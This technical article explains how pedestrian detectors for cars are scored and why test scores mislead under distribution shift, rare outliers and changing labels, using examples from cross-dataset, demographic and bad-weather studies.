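# Distribution shift, rare outliers and changing concepts in deployed vision systems, with pedestrian detection as the example

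## How pedestrian detectors are tested, and what a test score leaves out

A pedestrian detector is a trained model, now almost always a neural network, that finds people in camera images, draws boxes around them and gives each box a confidence score. Carmakers use these detectors in automatic emergency braking and in self-driving vehicles. Before a detector goes on the road, engineers run it on images in which annotators have marked the pedestrians, and they count its errors. The resulting score holds for images like those in the test. On the road, the detector may encounter a different mix of images, things that nobody had photographed, or scenes in which the correct answer has changed since the annotators did their work. How useful the score is then depends on which of these has happened and on what the score counts.

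### One image, from pixels to score

Suppose a car's camera photographs a street with three people in it: a woman crossing close ahead, a man on the pavement, and a child half hidden by a parked van. Annotators have drawn a box around each person, but the detector receives only the pixels. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) trains typical networks, which estimate for each position in the image whether the centre of a person lies there, how tall that person is, and how far to shift the centre to make the box fit.

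Suppose the detector returns five candidate boxes. Two overlap almost completely around the woman, with scores of 0.95 and 0.90. The man's box scores 0.70, a litter bin's 0.40 and the child's 0.30. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression deletes the lower-scoring of two heavily overlapping boxes, leaving one around the woman. A deployed system then discards any box that scores below its confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the woman's and the man's boxes, while lowering it to 0.25 also keeps the child's and the litter bin's.

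A scoring program then matches the surviving boxes to the annotators' boxes. For each pair, it divides the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together, and by convention a result above one half is a match. This is fairly lenient, because a box of the right size can be shifted sideways by almost a third of its width and still match. Each labelled person can match only one box. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) counts the match with the highest score as correct and any further box on the same person as a false alarm.

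The miss rate is the share of labelled people without a correct box, and recall is one minus the miss rate. False alarms per image are the average number of kept boxes in an image that match nobody. On our street, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 without changing the network reduces the miss rate from one third to zero and raises the number of false alarms from zero to one.

Each threshold gives a different miss rate and number of false alarms, so researchers publish summaries. One is the miss rate at a fixed level of false alarms. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 false alarms per image as a reasonable working point for a real system. At that level, a detector processing ten images a second would produce an average of one false box every second. The log-average miss rate is more common. It is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine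 false-alarm levels, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image. Feifel and colleagues list ten published detectors tested on CityPersons, a benchmark of city street images. Their log-average miss rates are 8.7% to 11.0% on the standard subset, and the reported rates for people less than 65% visible are 32.6% to 53.3%.

The other common summary is mAP50, which uses precision, the share of kept boxes that are correct. As the threshold falls, the detector keeps one more box at a time. The first two boxes, on the woman and the man, are correct, so precision is 1. It falls to two thirds with the box on the litter bin, then rises to three quarters with the box on the child. Averaging the precision at which each of the three people was found gives (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92. This is the average precision for one image; a benchmark pools the boxes from the whole test set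 before calculating it. The "m" stands for the mean over classes, such as pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and the "50" for the required overlap of 50%.

The log-average miss rate averages over many thresholds, but a car runs its detector at only one. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, eleven on each of four network designs, and looked for the threshold at which each missed the fewest nearby pedestrians. The detector that produced the fewest false detections at its threshold, 0.48 per image, came from the design with the worst log-average miss rate.

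The score also depends on which people are counted. *WiderPerson* (2019), a dataset of crowded scenes, follows older benchmarks in ignoring riders, partly visible people and dense crowds, so a detector is not penalized for missing or detecting them. The standard subset of CityPersons keeps only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, and Feifel and colleagues show that this filter can remove a person standing directly in front of the car. They therefore defined a group of nearby pedestrians by braking distance. At speed v, a car with processing time t and friction coefficient μ travels about v·t + v²/(2μg) before it stops, where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 30 km/h, with t = 0.4 seconds and a low μ of 0.3, the two terms round up to 4 and 12 metres. Adding 4 metres for the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car and a margin of 2 metres gives 22 metres.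 The CityPersons validation images contain 348 clearly visible people within roughly that range and 1,269 beyond it, so the usual score mostly reflects people far enough away for the car to stop in time. Seven of the 44 detectors missed at least one of the 348 even at a confidence threshold of 0.01, which keeps almost every box.

### What a random split measures

Most benchmarks begin as one collection of images, which researchers divide into a training set and a test set. If they divide it at random, the test images are a fair sample of the collection, and with enough of them the detector's average error will be close to its average error on all images gathered in the same way. This isn't guaranteed for images gathered differently. If the collection was made in three cities in summer, the test images also come from those cities in summer, and using ten times as many of them would not measure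 how well the detector works in snow.

Even this limited guarantee fails if the images come from video. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) describes the problem in VisDrone, a benchmark of 10,209 images taken from 288 drone videos. Neighbouring frames show the same street from almost the same angle, so a random split puts near-copies of training images in the test set. A model can then score well by memorising the background. The mistake is easy to make. One practitioner interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) recalled pooling the images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation.

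Having related frames in both the training and test sets can greatly inflate a detector's score. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025), a study of river cameras, reports that a small detector's mAP50 fell from 0.939 to 0.488 once related frames were no longer divided between the two sets. Part of that drop may have another cause, because the new split also changed which frames the model was trained and tested on.

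Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) controlled for this better in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, though they tested end-to-end driving models, which plan a path directly from sensor input, rather than pedestrian detectors. In the benchmark they examined, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model twice, once on the usual split and once on a split that kept training and test districts separate. They then compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, on a scale of 100, when they had never seen the district. A baseline without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. The model with the largest drop scored 6.9 points lower at spots that a training drive in the usual split had passed, and 0.7 points lower elsewhere.

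Engineers can assign each drive, or each district, entirely to either the training set or the test set, so that memorized scenes no longer raise the score. But if the collected data contains no fog, the test set won't either, however carefully the data is split.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A little notation makes the remaining gap easier to state. Let x be an image and y its correct labels, here the set of boxes around the people in it. A distribution gives the probability of each pair, and it factors into two parts:

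p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The first part, p(x), is how often each kind of image occurs. The second, p(y|x), describes the correct labels for a given image. We call the distribution that the test set is drawn from p_test, and the distribution in deployment p_use.

The kind of distribution shift that matters most here is covariate shift, in which p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Dark images become common, but annotators can still label people by the same rules.

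An outlier is an input from a region of x where p(x) is so small that the collected data contain few examples or none. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may do badly on rare inputs even when the two distributions are identical, because any finite sample has few examples from some regions.

Concept change is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the correct label or response for the same image changes. For example, some benchmarks ignore riders. If a carmaker decides that its cars must brake for riders too, the correct set of boxes for the same image grows to include them.

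These three problems can overlap. If a test collection has two foggy images among ten thousand and the detector is used in a foggy port, there is both a shift and a lack of data. The distinction still matters because a simple calculation can correct the test score for a pure shift but not for the other two problems.

### Correcting the score for a different mix

Imagine a test set of 1,000 images, 900 taken by day and 100 at night, each with one labelled person. The detector misses 10% of the people by day and 40% at night, so its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. (These figures are invented, though real detectors do lose accuracy in the dark.) In cars that drive half the time by day and half at night, the same detector misses 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%, almost twice the rate in the test, even though its day and night miss rates haven't changed.

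An engineer who knows the mix of images on the road can calculate the 25% from the old test set by weighting each test image by w(x) = p_use(x)/p_test(x). An image then counts for more if its kind is more common on the road than in the test set.

| | Test images | Misses | Weight | Weighted images | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 90 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 | 500 | 50 |
| Night | 100 | 40 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 500 | 200 |
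| Total | 1,000 | 130 | | 1,000 | 250 |

The weighted miss rate is 250 / 1,000 = 25%. The weighting works because multiplying an error by p_use/p_test before averaging over p_test cancels p_test and leaves the average over p_use. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces this importance weighting to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira's work of 2000. Researchers use it mostly to train models, but the same algebra applies to scoring them.

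The correction also makes the score noisier. In the example, half of the corrected score depends on 100 night images, so the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, rises from about 1 percentage point to about 2.5. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a compromise, raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the noise but leaves the correction incomplete. With a power of one half, the example gives 17.5%, which is less noisy than the full correction but still well below the true value.

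The engineer must also know p_use, but nobody can list the probability of every possible image, so in practice people sort images into categories. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) uses five factors with two values each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which make 32 combinations. It measures the mismatch between a set of test scenarios and the road by adding up the absolute differences in share over all categories and halving the sum. For the day-and-night example the result is 0.4, where 0 means identical mixes and 1 means mixes with nothing in common. The paper reports a range instead of a single value because the shares on the road are estimated from limited observation. Images within a category can also differ. If the night images in the test come from lit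 city streets and the cars drive on unlit country roads, a weight of 5 on "night" is applied to the wrong miss rate.

Suppose the roads are 45% day, 45% night and 10% fog, and the detector misses 10% of people by day, 40% at night and 70% in fog. The true miss rate is 4.5% + 18% + 7% = 29.5%. If the test set has no foggy images, the weight for fog would be 0.1 divided by zero, and there is no image to apply it to. The weighted sum over the other images is 22.5%, and nothing in the data shows that 7 points are missing. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that weighting is exact if the collected data covers everything that occurs in use. They also prove that if it does not, the weighted error is too low for every model, provided that the measure of error is always above zero.

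A single foggy image among the 1,000 would hardly help. Its weight would be 0.1 / 0.001 = 100, so finding or missing the one person in it would move the score by 10 percentage points. Fang and colleagues propose collecting some labelled examples from deployment, separating those of a kind missing from the old collection, and adding the error on them as a separate term. This works for fog, which an engineer can photograph, but it helps less with things nobody has thought of. Statistics can put only a loose upper limit on the rate of events that have not yet occurred.

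The method also fails when the concept changes, because the weights depend only on the images and the change is in the labels. Suppose the mix of images on the road is the same as in the test, which has 100 labelled pedestrians, and the detector misses 25 of them. The same images contain 25 riders whom the annotators were told to ignore, and the detector misses 15 of those. Once riders count as pedestrians, the miss rate is 40 out of 125, or 32%. But p(x) has not changed, so every weight equals one, and the "corrected" score stays at 25% until someone labels the riders.

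In practice an engineer sees only that performance has dropped and has to work out why. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a method for this, which requires some labelled data from use. They construct a shared distribution, concentrated on inputs that are common in both settings, because only there can one compare p(y|x) before and after. The drop then splits into three terms:

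- the extra error, under the old labels, from moving from the old mix to the shared one, which is large if hard but familiar inputs have become more frequent;
- the change in error on the shared inputs themselves, which is large if p(y|x) has changed;
- the extra error, under the new labels, from moving from the shared mix to the new one, which is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

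With their formula, the shared mix for the day-and-night example is about 79% day and 21% night, with a miss rate of 16.2%. The rise from 13% to 25% therefore divides into 3.2 points from familiar hard cases becoming more common, zero from a change in p(y|x), and 8.8 points from new inputs. The zero is the informative part, since it rules out a change in the labels. Cai and colleagues admit that the split between the other two terms is somewhat arbitrary. The remedies are reweighting or adapting the model for the first term, new labels or additional input features for the second, and targeted data collection for the third.

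### The operational design domain

Another way to deal with a mismatch is to keep the vehicle out of the conditions that cause it. The engineering standard SAE J3016, as reproduced in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), defines a driving system's operational design domain as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include roads, speeds, weather and light. Standardland's *ODD* includes the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

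*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system with such limits should engage only inside them, and should promptly fall back to something safe, such as a controlled stop, if conditions change on the way. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the manufacturer must therefore show that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, as well as showing that it performs well inside the limits. A daylight-only car would have the example's 10% miss rate only if it could detect dusk.

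Regulators have begun to require this kind of statement. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A companion regulation on vehicle approval is still pending and will be considered adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object (United Nations, 2026).

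However, the domain is a list of permitted conditions that doesn't specify how often each one occurs. A test set can include every condition on the list and still have nine day images for every night image. The list also doesn't exclude outliers, because something that no training image contains can stand on a mapped street at noon in fine weather. The conditions a vehicle actually meets are often broader than those it was designed for. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the standard ISO 34503 calls the actual conditions the target operational domain.

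### From a box to the brakes

A missed detection also does not necessarily lead to a collision, because the detector is only one part of the system. Sinha and colleagues describe a common design for autonomous machines in which perception, prediction, planning and control modules run in sequence. For a car and a pedestrian, it helps to divide perception into detection and tracking. Detection finds the person in one image. Tracking links the boxes from successive images into one moving object and estimates its speed and direction. Prediction estimates where the person will be in the next few seconds. Planning decides whether the paths will cross and whether to brake, and control applies the brakes.

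Each step can fail even when the one before it works. The detector may box a person in every image while the tracker treats the boxes as a series of new objects, none with a long enough history to show its motion. The prediction step may wrongly forecast that a walking person will stop at the kerb. The planner may hold off braking because earlier false alarms led its engineers to make it brake less readily. Even if all the software works, the command may come too late for the car to stop in the distance that remains. In an end-to-end model of the kind that Poh and colleagues tested, one network performs most of these steps, so it is harder to tell afterwards which one failed.

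The chain can also absorb errors. At 30 km/h a car covers about 0.8 metres between images if its camera takes ten a second, so a tracker that bridges one missed image loses little. But misses tend to persist, because darkness, or a coat the colour of the road, affects the next image as much as the current one. Sinha and colleagues therefore distinguish sporadic errors, which a system may tolerate, from the consistent errors that a shifted condition brings. If misses were independent, a detector with a miss rate of 25% would miss the same person five times in a row only about once in a thousand sequences. Five consecutive misses use up about 4 of the 22 metres the car needs to stop. A benchmark scores each image separately, so its miss rate is the same whether the misses are scattered over many people or all fall on one.

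## Detectors trained in one place and tested in another

To find out how well a detector works in a new city, researchers train it on one dataset and test it on a second without further training. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) did this with several of the best pedestrian detectors of the time. Four of them had more than twice the miss rate of the same designs trained on the second dataset. Performance fell more for detectors designed specifically for pedestrians than for general object detectors.

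### Three sets of street images

The main comparisons use three driving datasets, filmed through the front windscreens of cars.

| | Caltech | CityPersons | EuroCity Persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Los Angeles | 27 cities in and near Germany | 31 cities in 12 European countries |
| Images | 42,782 | 2,975 | 21,795 |
| Labelled people | 13,674 | 19,238 | 201,323 |
| Different people | 1,273 | 19,238 | 201,323 |
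| People per image | 0.32 | 6.5 | 9.2 |

Caltech comes from ten hours of video, and each person appears in an average of about eleven frames. It has 0.32 people per image, so at least two images in three show nobody. CityPersons has far fewer images, but no person appears twice and people often stand close together. EuroCity Persons covers all seasons, by day and by night, though Hasan and colleagues used only its daytime images. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pedestrian Detection*, a follow-up to the first study, that EuroCity Persons closely resembles CityPersons in camera position, image resolution and region. Moving a detector between those two datasets should therefore be the easy case.

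### Miss rates at home and away

All three general detectors in the table below belong to the Faster R-CNN family, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Cascade R-CNN repeats the second step several times to remove more false boxes. The figures are log-average miss rates, in per cent, on the standard subset. Each "rise" is how many points higher a detector's miss rate was than that of the same design trained on the dataset used for the test.

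| Detector | Trained and tested on Caltech | CityPersons to Caltech | Rise | Trained and tested on CityPersons | Caltech to CityPersons | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Specialised* | | | | | | |
| ALFNet | 6.1 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, adapted | 8.7 | 21.1 | 12.4 | 15.4 | 46.9 | 31.5 |
| CSP | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 | 32.7 |
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 41.4 | 32.6 |
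| *General* | | | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN, plain | 12.2 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 24.1 | 52.4 | 28.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, newer network | 9.7 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 16.4 | 40.8 | 24.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 36.5 | 25.3 |

In both directions, every specialised detector lost more points than every general one. Despite its larger drop, BGCNet still had a lower miss rate on Caltech than two of the three general detectors. All seven detectors did very badly on CityPersons after training on Caltech, which Hasan and colleagues attribute to how few people Caltech contains.

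The detectors differ in other ways, including the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN are easier to compare because both use the HRNet backbone. When tested on Caltech, BGCNet does better than Cascade R-CNN if both train on Caltech (4.1% against 6.2%) but worse if both train on CityPersons (10.2% against 8.8%).

The comparison between the two older versions of Faster R-CNN is closer to a controlled experiment. Hasan and colleagues ran the detector with and without the adaptations for pedestrians that the CityPersons team had developed for its own dataset. When both versions were trained on CityPersons, the adapted one had a miss rate 8.7 points lower on CityPersons but 3.5 points higher on Caltech. When they were trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, the adapted version's miss rate was 5.5 points lower. The adaptations also helped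 when training and testing both used Caltech.

Hasan and colleagues also gave CSP the HRNet backbone and compared it with Cascade R-CNN on ten transfers between datasets, some with training photographs collected from the web. Cascade R-CNN had the lower miss rate in nine. The exception was training on CrowdHuman, a web collection with about 23 people per image, and testing on CityPersons, where the miss rate was 11.8% for CSP and 15.1% for Cascade R-CNN. For people 50 to 75 pixels tall, CSP had the lower miss rate in three of the ten transfers.

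CSP did surprisingly poorly on EuroCity Persons even when trained there, scoring 19.4% against 6.9% for Cascade R-CNN. When both were trained on CityPersons instead, CSP got only 0.2 points worse, because it was already doing poorly, while Cascade R-CNN got 10.5 points worse. This weakens the EuroCity comparisons as evidence about transfer. The general detectors' advantage is clearest on Caltech.

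In the follow-up, Hasan and colleagues replaced HRNet, a convolutional network, with the Swin Transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of an image. The transformer did better between the similar European datasets, with 14.8% against 17.4% when trained on CityPersons and tested on EuroCity Persons. It did much worse when trained on CrowdHuman and tested on Caltech, with 10.1% against 3.4%. Hasan and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks coped better with large shifts, although the transformer did better in one of their six transfers from web collections. They suggested that researchers had not yet learned how best to train transformers, so the conclusion applies to the transformers of 2022.

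### What changes between places

Some of the differences follow from camera geometry. On a flat road, a person of height H at distance Z appears about f·H/Z pixels tall, where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. Someone 1.7 metres tall appears 50 pixels tall at 68 metres when f = 2,000, but at 34 metres with a wider lens of f = 1,000. The standard subset includes only people at least 50 pixels tall, so changing the lens affects both how large people appear and which of them count towards the score.

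Camera height also affects where people appear in the image. If the camera is c metres above the road, a person's feet appear f·c/Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels and Z is the distance to the person. A person H metres tall is f·H/Z pixels tall in the image. Dividing this height by the distance from the horizon to the feet gives H/c, which doesn't depend on the lens or on Z. For the same person, the ratio is about 1.3 with a camera at 1.3 metres and about 0.7 with a camera at 2.5 metres, as in a lorry. A network trained on images from the lower camera can learn to use this ratio to reject false boxes, but in the lorry it may reject real people.

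Clothing and street layout also vary from place to place. Hasan and colleagues show examples of hooded raincoats and umbrellas in the Netherlands, and of a crowded Italian city centre where people block one another from view. The streets in the Caltech dataset are nearly empty, so a detector trained on it gets few examples of such crowds.

Annotators' habits change what counts as a correct answer, so a move between datasets can include concept change as well as distribution shift. CSP relies on a fixed ratio of width to height, which every box in Caltech and CityPersons shares, but the ratio varies in EuroCity Persons. Suppose CSP draws every box 0.4 times as wide as it is tall, and an annotator has drawn a tight box, 100 pixels tall and 18 wide, around someone seen from the side. Even if CSP's box is perfectly centred and the right height, the two boxes overlap on only 18/40, or 45%, of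 their combined area. The scoring program then counts both a missed person and a false alarm. This may partly explain CSP's odd 19.4%. Hasan and colleagues also attribute its weak transfer to the lack of a step, present in two-stage detectors, that aligns the image features with each candidate box.

Tuning can make a detector depend on regularities of one dataset. Faster R-CNN starts from anchors, template boxes of preset sizes that it adjusts to fit each object. If engineers choose the sizes to match the people in CityPersons, many templates can be too large or too small for people in images taken with a different lens. Choosing among saved versions of a network has a similar effect. Feifel and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest log-average miss rate on the CityPersons validation images. When many research groups compete on one such score for years, they may settle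 on designs that exploit features found only in that dataset.

### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

Detectors still lose a lot of accuracy in recent cross-dataset tests. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same detector separately on each of four datasets, using the same method, and tested each version on all four. Two of the datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, contain street scenes. Cityscapes is the source of the CityPersons images, and BDD100K is an American collection that includes night, rain and snow. The other two, COCO and Objects365, contain everyday photographs. The scores are average precision over all shared classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. They are averaged over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, which makes them stricter than mAP50.

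The detector trained on BDD100K scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, where a detector trained on Cityscapes scored 0.402. The drop was much larger in the other direction. The Cityscapes detector scored 0.025 on BDD100K, where the BDD100K detector scored 0.298. (These directions follow the paper's tables and abstract; its text reverses them.) The two detectors trained on everyday photographs scored 0.206 and 0.268 on Cityscapes, while the Cityscapes detector scored only 0.015 on COCO. The Cityscapes detector had the lowest score on each of the other three datasets. But the BDD100K detector, also trained only on street scenes, did better on Cityscapes than either detector trained on everyday photographs.

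A detector might lose points on a new dataset for using a different word for the same kind of object. To see how much of the loss this caused, Chakraborty and colleagues matched each predicted name to the most similar name in the test dataset. This added at most 0.036 to any score, so most of the loss has other causes. The matching corrected only the names, so any loss from annotators in two places drawing boxes differently remains.

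People can see the differences too. In the same study, 78 participants judged whether the two images in each pair came from the same dataset, and 84% of their answers were correct.

*Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) also reports a severe loss in a test on pedestrians alone. A detector trained on KITTI, an older driving dataset, reached an average precision of 11.1% on BDD100K, 56.2 points below its score on KITTI. The researchers trained it from random initial weights to isolate the effect of the training data, so the score is lower than one would expect from a commercial detector. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise used a standard network from the previous decade. These studies show that the datasets still differ greatly, but they don't measure how well the best detectors of 2026 transfer between them.

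### The same problem inside one dataset

A detector can also have a good average score but do badly on some groups of people in a dataset. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) examined this by age, gender and skin tone in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*. They ran eight existing detectors, four general and four specialised, on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K.

Two annotators independently used appearance to label each clearly visible person of at least 50 pixels as a child or an adult, and as male or female. A third person settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.83 and 0.93 for age. For skin tone, Li and colleagues used existing labels for BDD100K, covering 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people.

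On average, the eight detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. All of them missed children more often, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The relative gap was widest for the general detectors. Cascade R-CNN, for example, missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children.

Only 591 of the 20,115 people labelled by age (2.9%) were children, so how often detectors miss children barely affects the overall miss rate of about 24%. Outside a school, where half the pedestrians might be children, the overall miss rate would be about 34%.

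Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size. Children have smaller bounding boxes, and so do the people the detectors miss. A 1.1-metre child 20 metres away is as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult 31 metres away. If height in pixels were the whole cause, the detector would miss the two equally often, but the car would have 11 metres less in which to stop for the child. A direct check would compare children and adults whose boxes are the same height. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) makes this kind of comparison between poses, such as different leg positions.

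Too few children in the training data could be another cause. Li and colleagues tested for imbalance by removing up to 80% of the adults from the test images, and the gap between children and adults remained. But removing adults at random should not change the share of adults missed. Researchers would have to retrain the detectors with more children to learn whether that would help.

The result for skin tone changed between versions of the study. The study first appeared as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, and an early version reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 7.1 points in daylight and 9.7 at night. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* publicised that finding. In the later version, whose final title is *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors miss light-skinned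 people slightly more often, by 0.4 points overall and 3.2 at night. The gaps for age hardly changed, going from 22.1 points by day and 26.6 by night to 22.5 and 25.5. The gap between men and women stayed close to zero by day and at about 3.4 points by night, with women missed more often.

The average gap by skin tone was small, but its direction varied between detectors. The four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while three of the four specialised ones missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. An earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), found that detectors were worse at detecting people with the three darker skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The evidence for a gap by age is therefore much stronger than for one by skin tone, although *Beyond Overall Accuracy* lists both as known biases.

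On BDD100K, the general detectors missed 3% to 8% of people and the specialised ones missed 43% to 65%. Design may not explain the whole gap, because Li and colleagues used ready-trained models whose training data may also have differed. Their miss rate also does not account for how many false alarms each detector produced.

### Training on broader data

The most obvious remedy is to train on images from more places. Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 10.9% on CityPersons after training only on EuroCity Persons, slightly lower than the 11.2% it had after training on CityPersons itself. Training on CrowdHuman, a collection of web images, reduced the miss rate on Caltech to 3.4%, from 6.2% with Caltech's own images. But it did worse than training on local images for the more crowded European datasets, with miss rates of 15.1% on CityPersons and 17.9% on EuroCity Persons.

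The order of training mattered too. Hasan and colleagues trained a detector first on Wider Pedestrian, which has 90,000 images from streets and surveillance cameras, and then on EuroCity Persons, which is closer to the intended use. Its miss rate was 9.7% on CityPersons and 2.5% on Caltech, with no training images from either. Mixing the two training datasets with CrowdHuman in a single run gave a miss rate of 10.9% on CityPersons. The gain did not extend to people who were mostly hidden. The detector trained in sequence missed 37.7% of them on CityPersons, compared with 37.0% after training on CityPersons itself.

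A large dataset can still lack variety. *Descriptor* (2026) compared infrared datasets by training a detector on each and testing it on the others. Detectors trained on LLVIP transferred poorly, even though LLVIP was far larger than most of the other datasets. Caltech has fourteen times as many images as CityPersons, but detectors trained on Caltech did much worse on CityPersons than detectors trained on CityPersons did on Caltech. An engineer buying more data should therefore consider the number of places, cameras and different people before the number of images.

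### Local labels and large pretrained models

If the vehicles will work in a known city, engineers can continue training the detector on labelled images from that city. When Hasan and colleagues added the 2,975 CityPersons images as a third stage of training, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate on CityPersons fell from 9.7% to 7.5%, and its miss rate for mostly hidden people fell from 37.7% to 28.0%. Some of this gain may come from learning how the local annotators draw boxes, which would improve the score without making anyone safer. CSP improved more than Cascade R-CNN and reached a lower overall miss rate of 7.1%. So a design tuned to one benchmark may be a reasonable choice for a vehicle that stays in similar streets, if local labels are available for training.

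The newest remedy is to start with a large vision model pretrained on varied images, often with text. Some of these models are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a user names. They can work in a new place without local training, though often not well. *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception of Roadside Infrastructure* (2026) tested four of them on roadside objects in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The best reached an mAP50 of 28.9% without local training and 83.1% after training on local labels. These objects were not pedestrians, and part of the improvement may come from learning what the local categories mean.

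A pretrained model can also be combined with a detector trained for the task. In *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), the large model Grounding DINO scored 34.3% alone on street scenes with added fog, and 52.9% when combined with knowledge from a detector trained on the clear scenes. Pretraining may also help with the camera geometry described above. *MV2GF* (2026) uses a model pretrained on scene geometry to find pedestrians with several cameras at once. It outperformed eight earlier methods on camera arrangements absent from its training data.

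*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) warns that large pretrained models remain vulnerable to distribution shift. Further training can also make them worse at what they already do well. *Robust Onion* (2026) reports that GLIP, an open-vocabulary detector, did poorly on COCO's everyday photographs after being trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. Training only a small addition to the unchanged detector preserved almost all of its accuracy on COCO but made it less robust on the road than full training did. Engineers who adapt a detector to a new city therefore need to test it again in the old one.

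## Clear-day detectors tested in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Weather and light can also change on streets where a detector already works well. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images alone and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The detector that scored best on clear days found 55% of the people in clear daytime images and 36% of those in night images. The daytime images were taken in the United States and the night images in Switzerland, so not all of that difference is due to darkness.

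### The experiment

Mahin and colleagues used 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K for training and another 3,563 for testing. The bad-weather images came from the ACDC dataset. Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) recorded it with a GoPro camera over several days of driving around Switzerland and kept only the stretches where the fog, rain, snow or darkness was intense, so ACDC is a harder test than average conditions of these kinds.

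The five detectors were each trained for 100 passes over a set of images with no bad weather. Three were versions of YOLO, a fast design that predicts all its boxes in one step, and the other two were Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer. The table gives results for detecting people, in per cent, for YOLO11m, which had the best average score on clear days.

| | Images | Labelled people | Precision | Recall | mAP50 | Loss in mAP50 relative to clear |
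|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (BDD100K) | 3,563 | 4,242 | 75.3 | 55.2 | 63.9 | |
| Fog (ACDC) | 490 | 238 | 72.4 | 45.4 | 57.3 | 10 |
| Rain (ACDC) | 1,661 | 1,826 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 48.8 | 24 |
| Snow (ACDC) | 496 | 778 | 81.1 | 47.3 | 57.5 | 10 |
| Night (ACDC) | 487 | 829 | 73.9 | 36.2 | 41.8 | 35 |

Precision changed much less than recall. For every 100 labelled people, YOLO11m found about 55 on a clear day and produced 18 false boxes. At night it found 36 and produced 13 false boxes. It therefore fails in the dark mainly by producing no box for a person, and nothing in its output shows that it missed someone.

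Recall is low even on clear days. One likely reason is that Mahin and colleagues shrank the images to 768 pixels, which reduces a person 50 pixels tall in a 1,280-pixel-wide image to 30 pixels.

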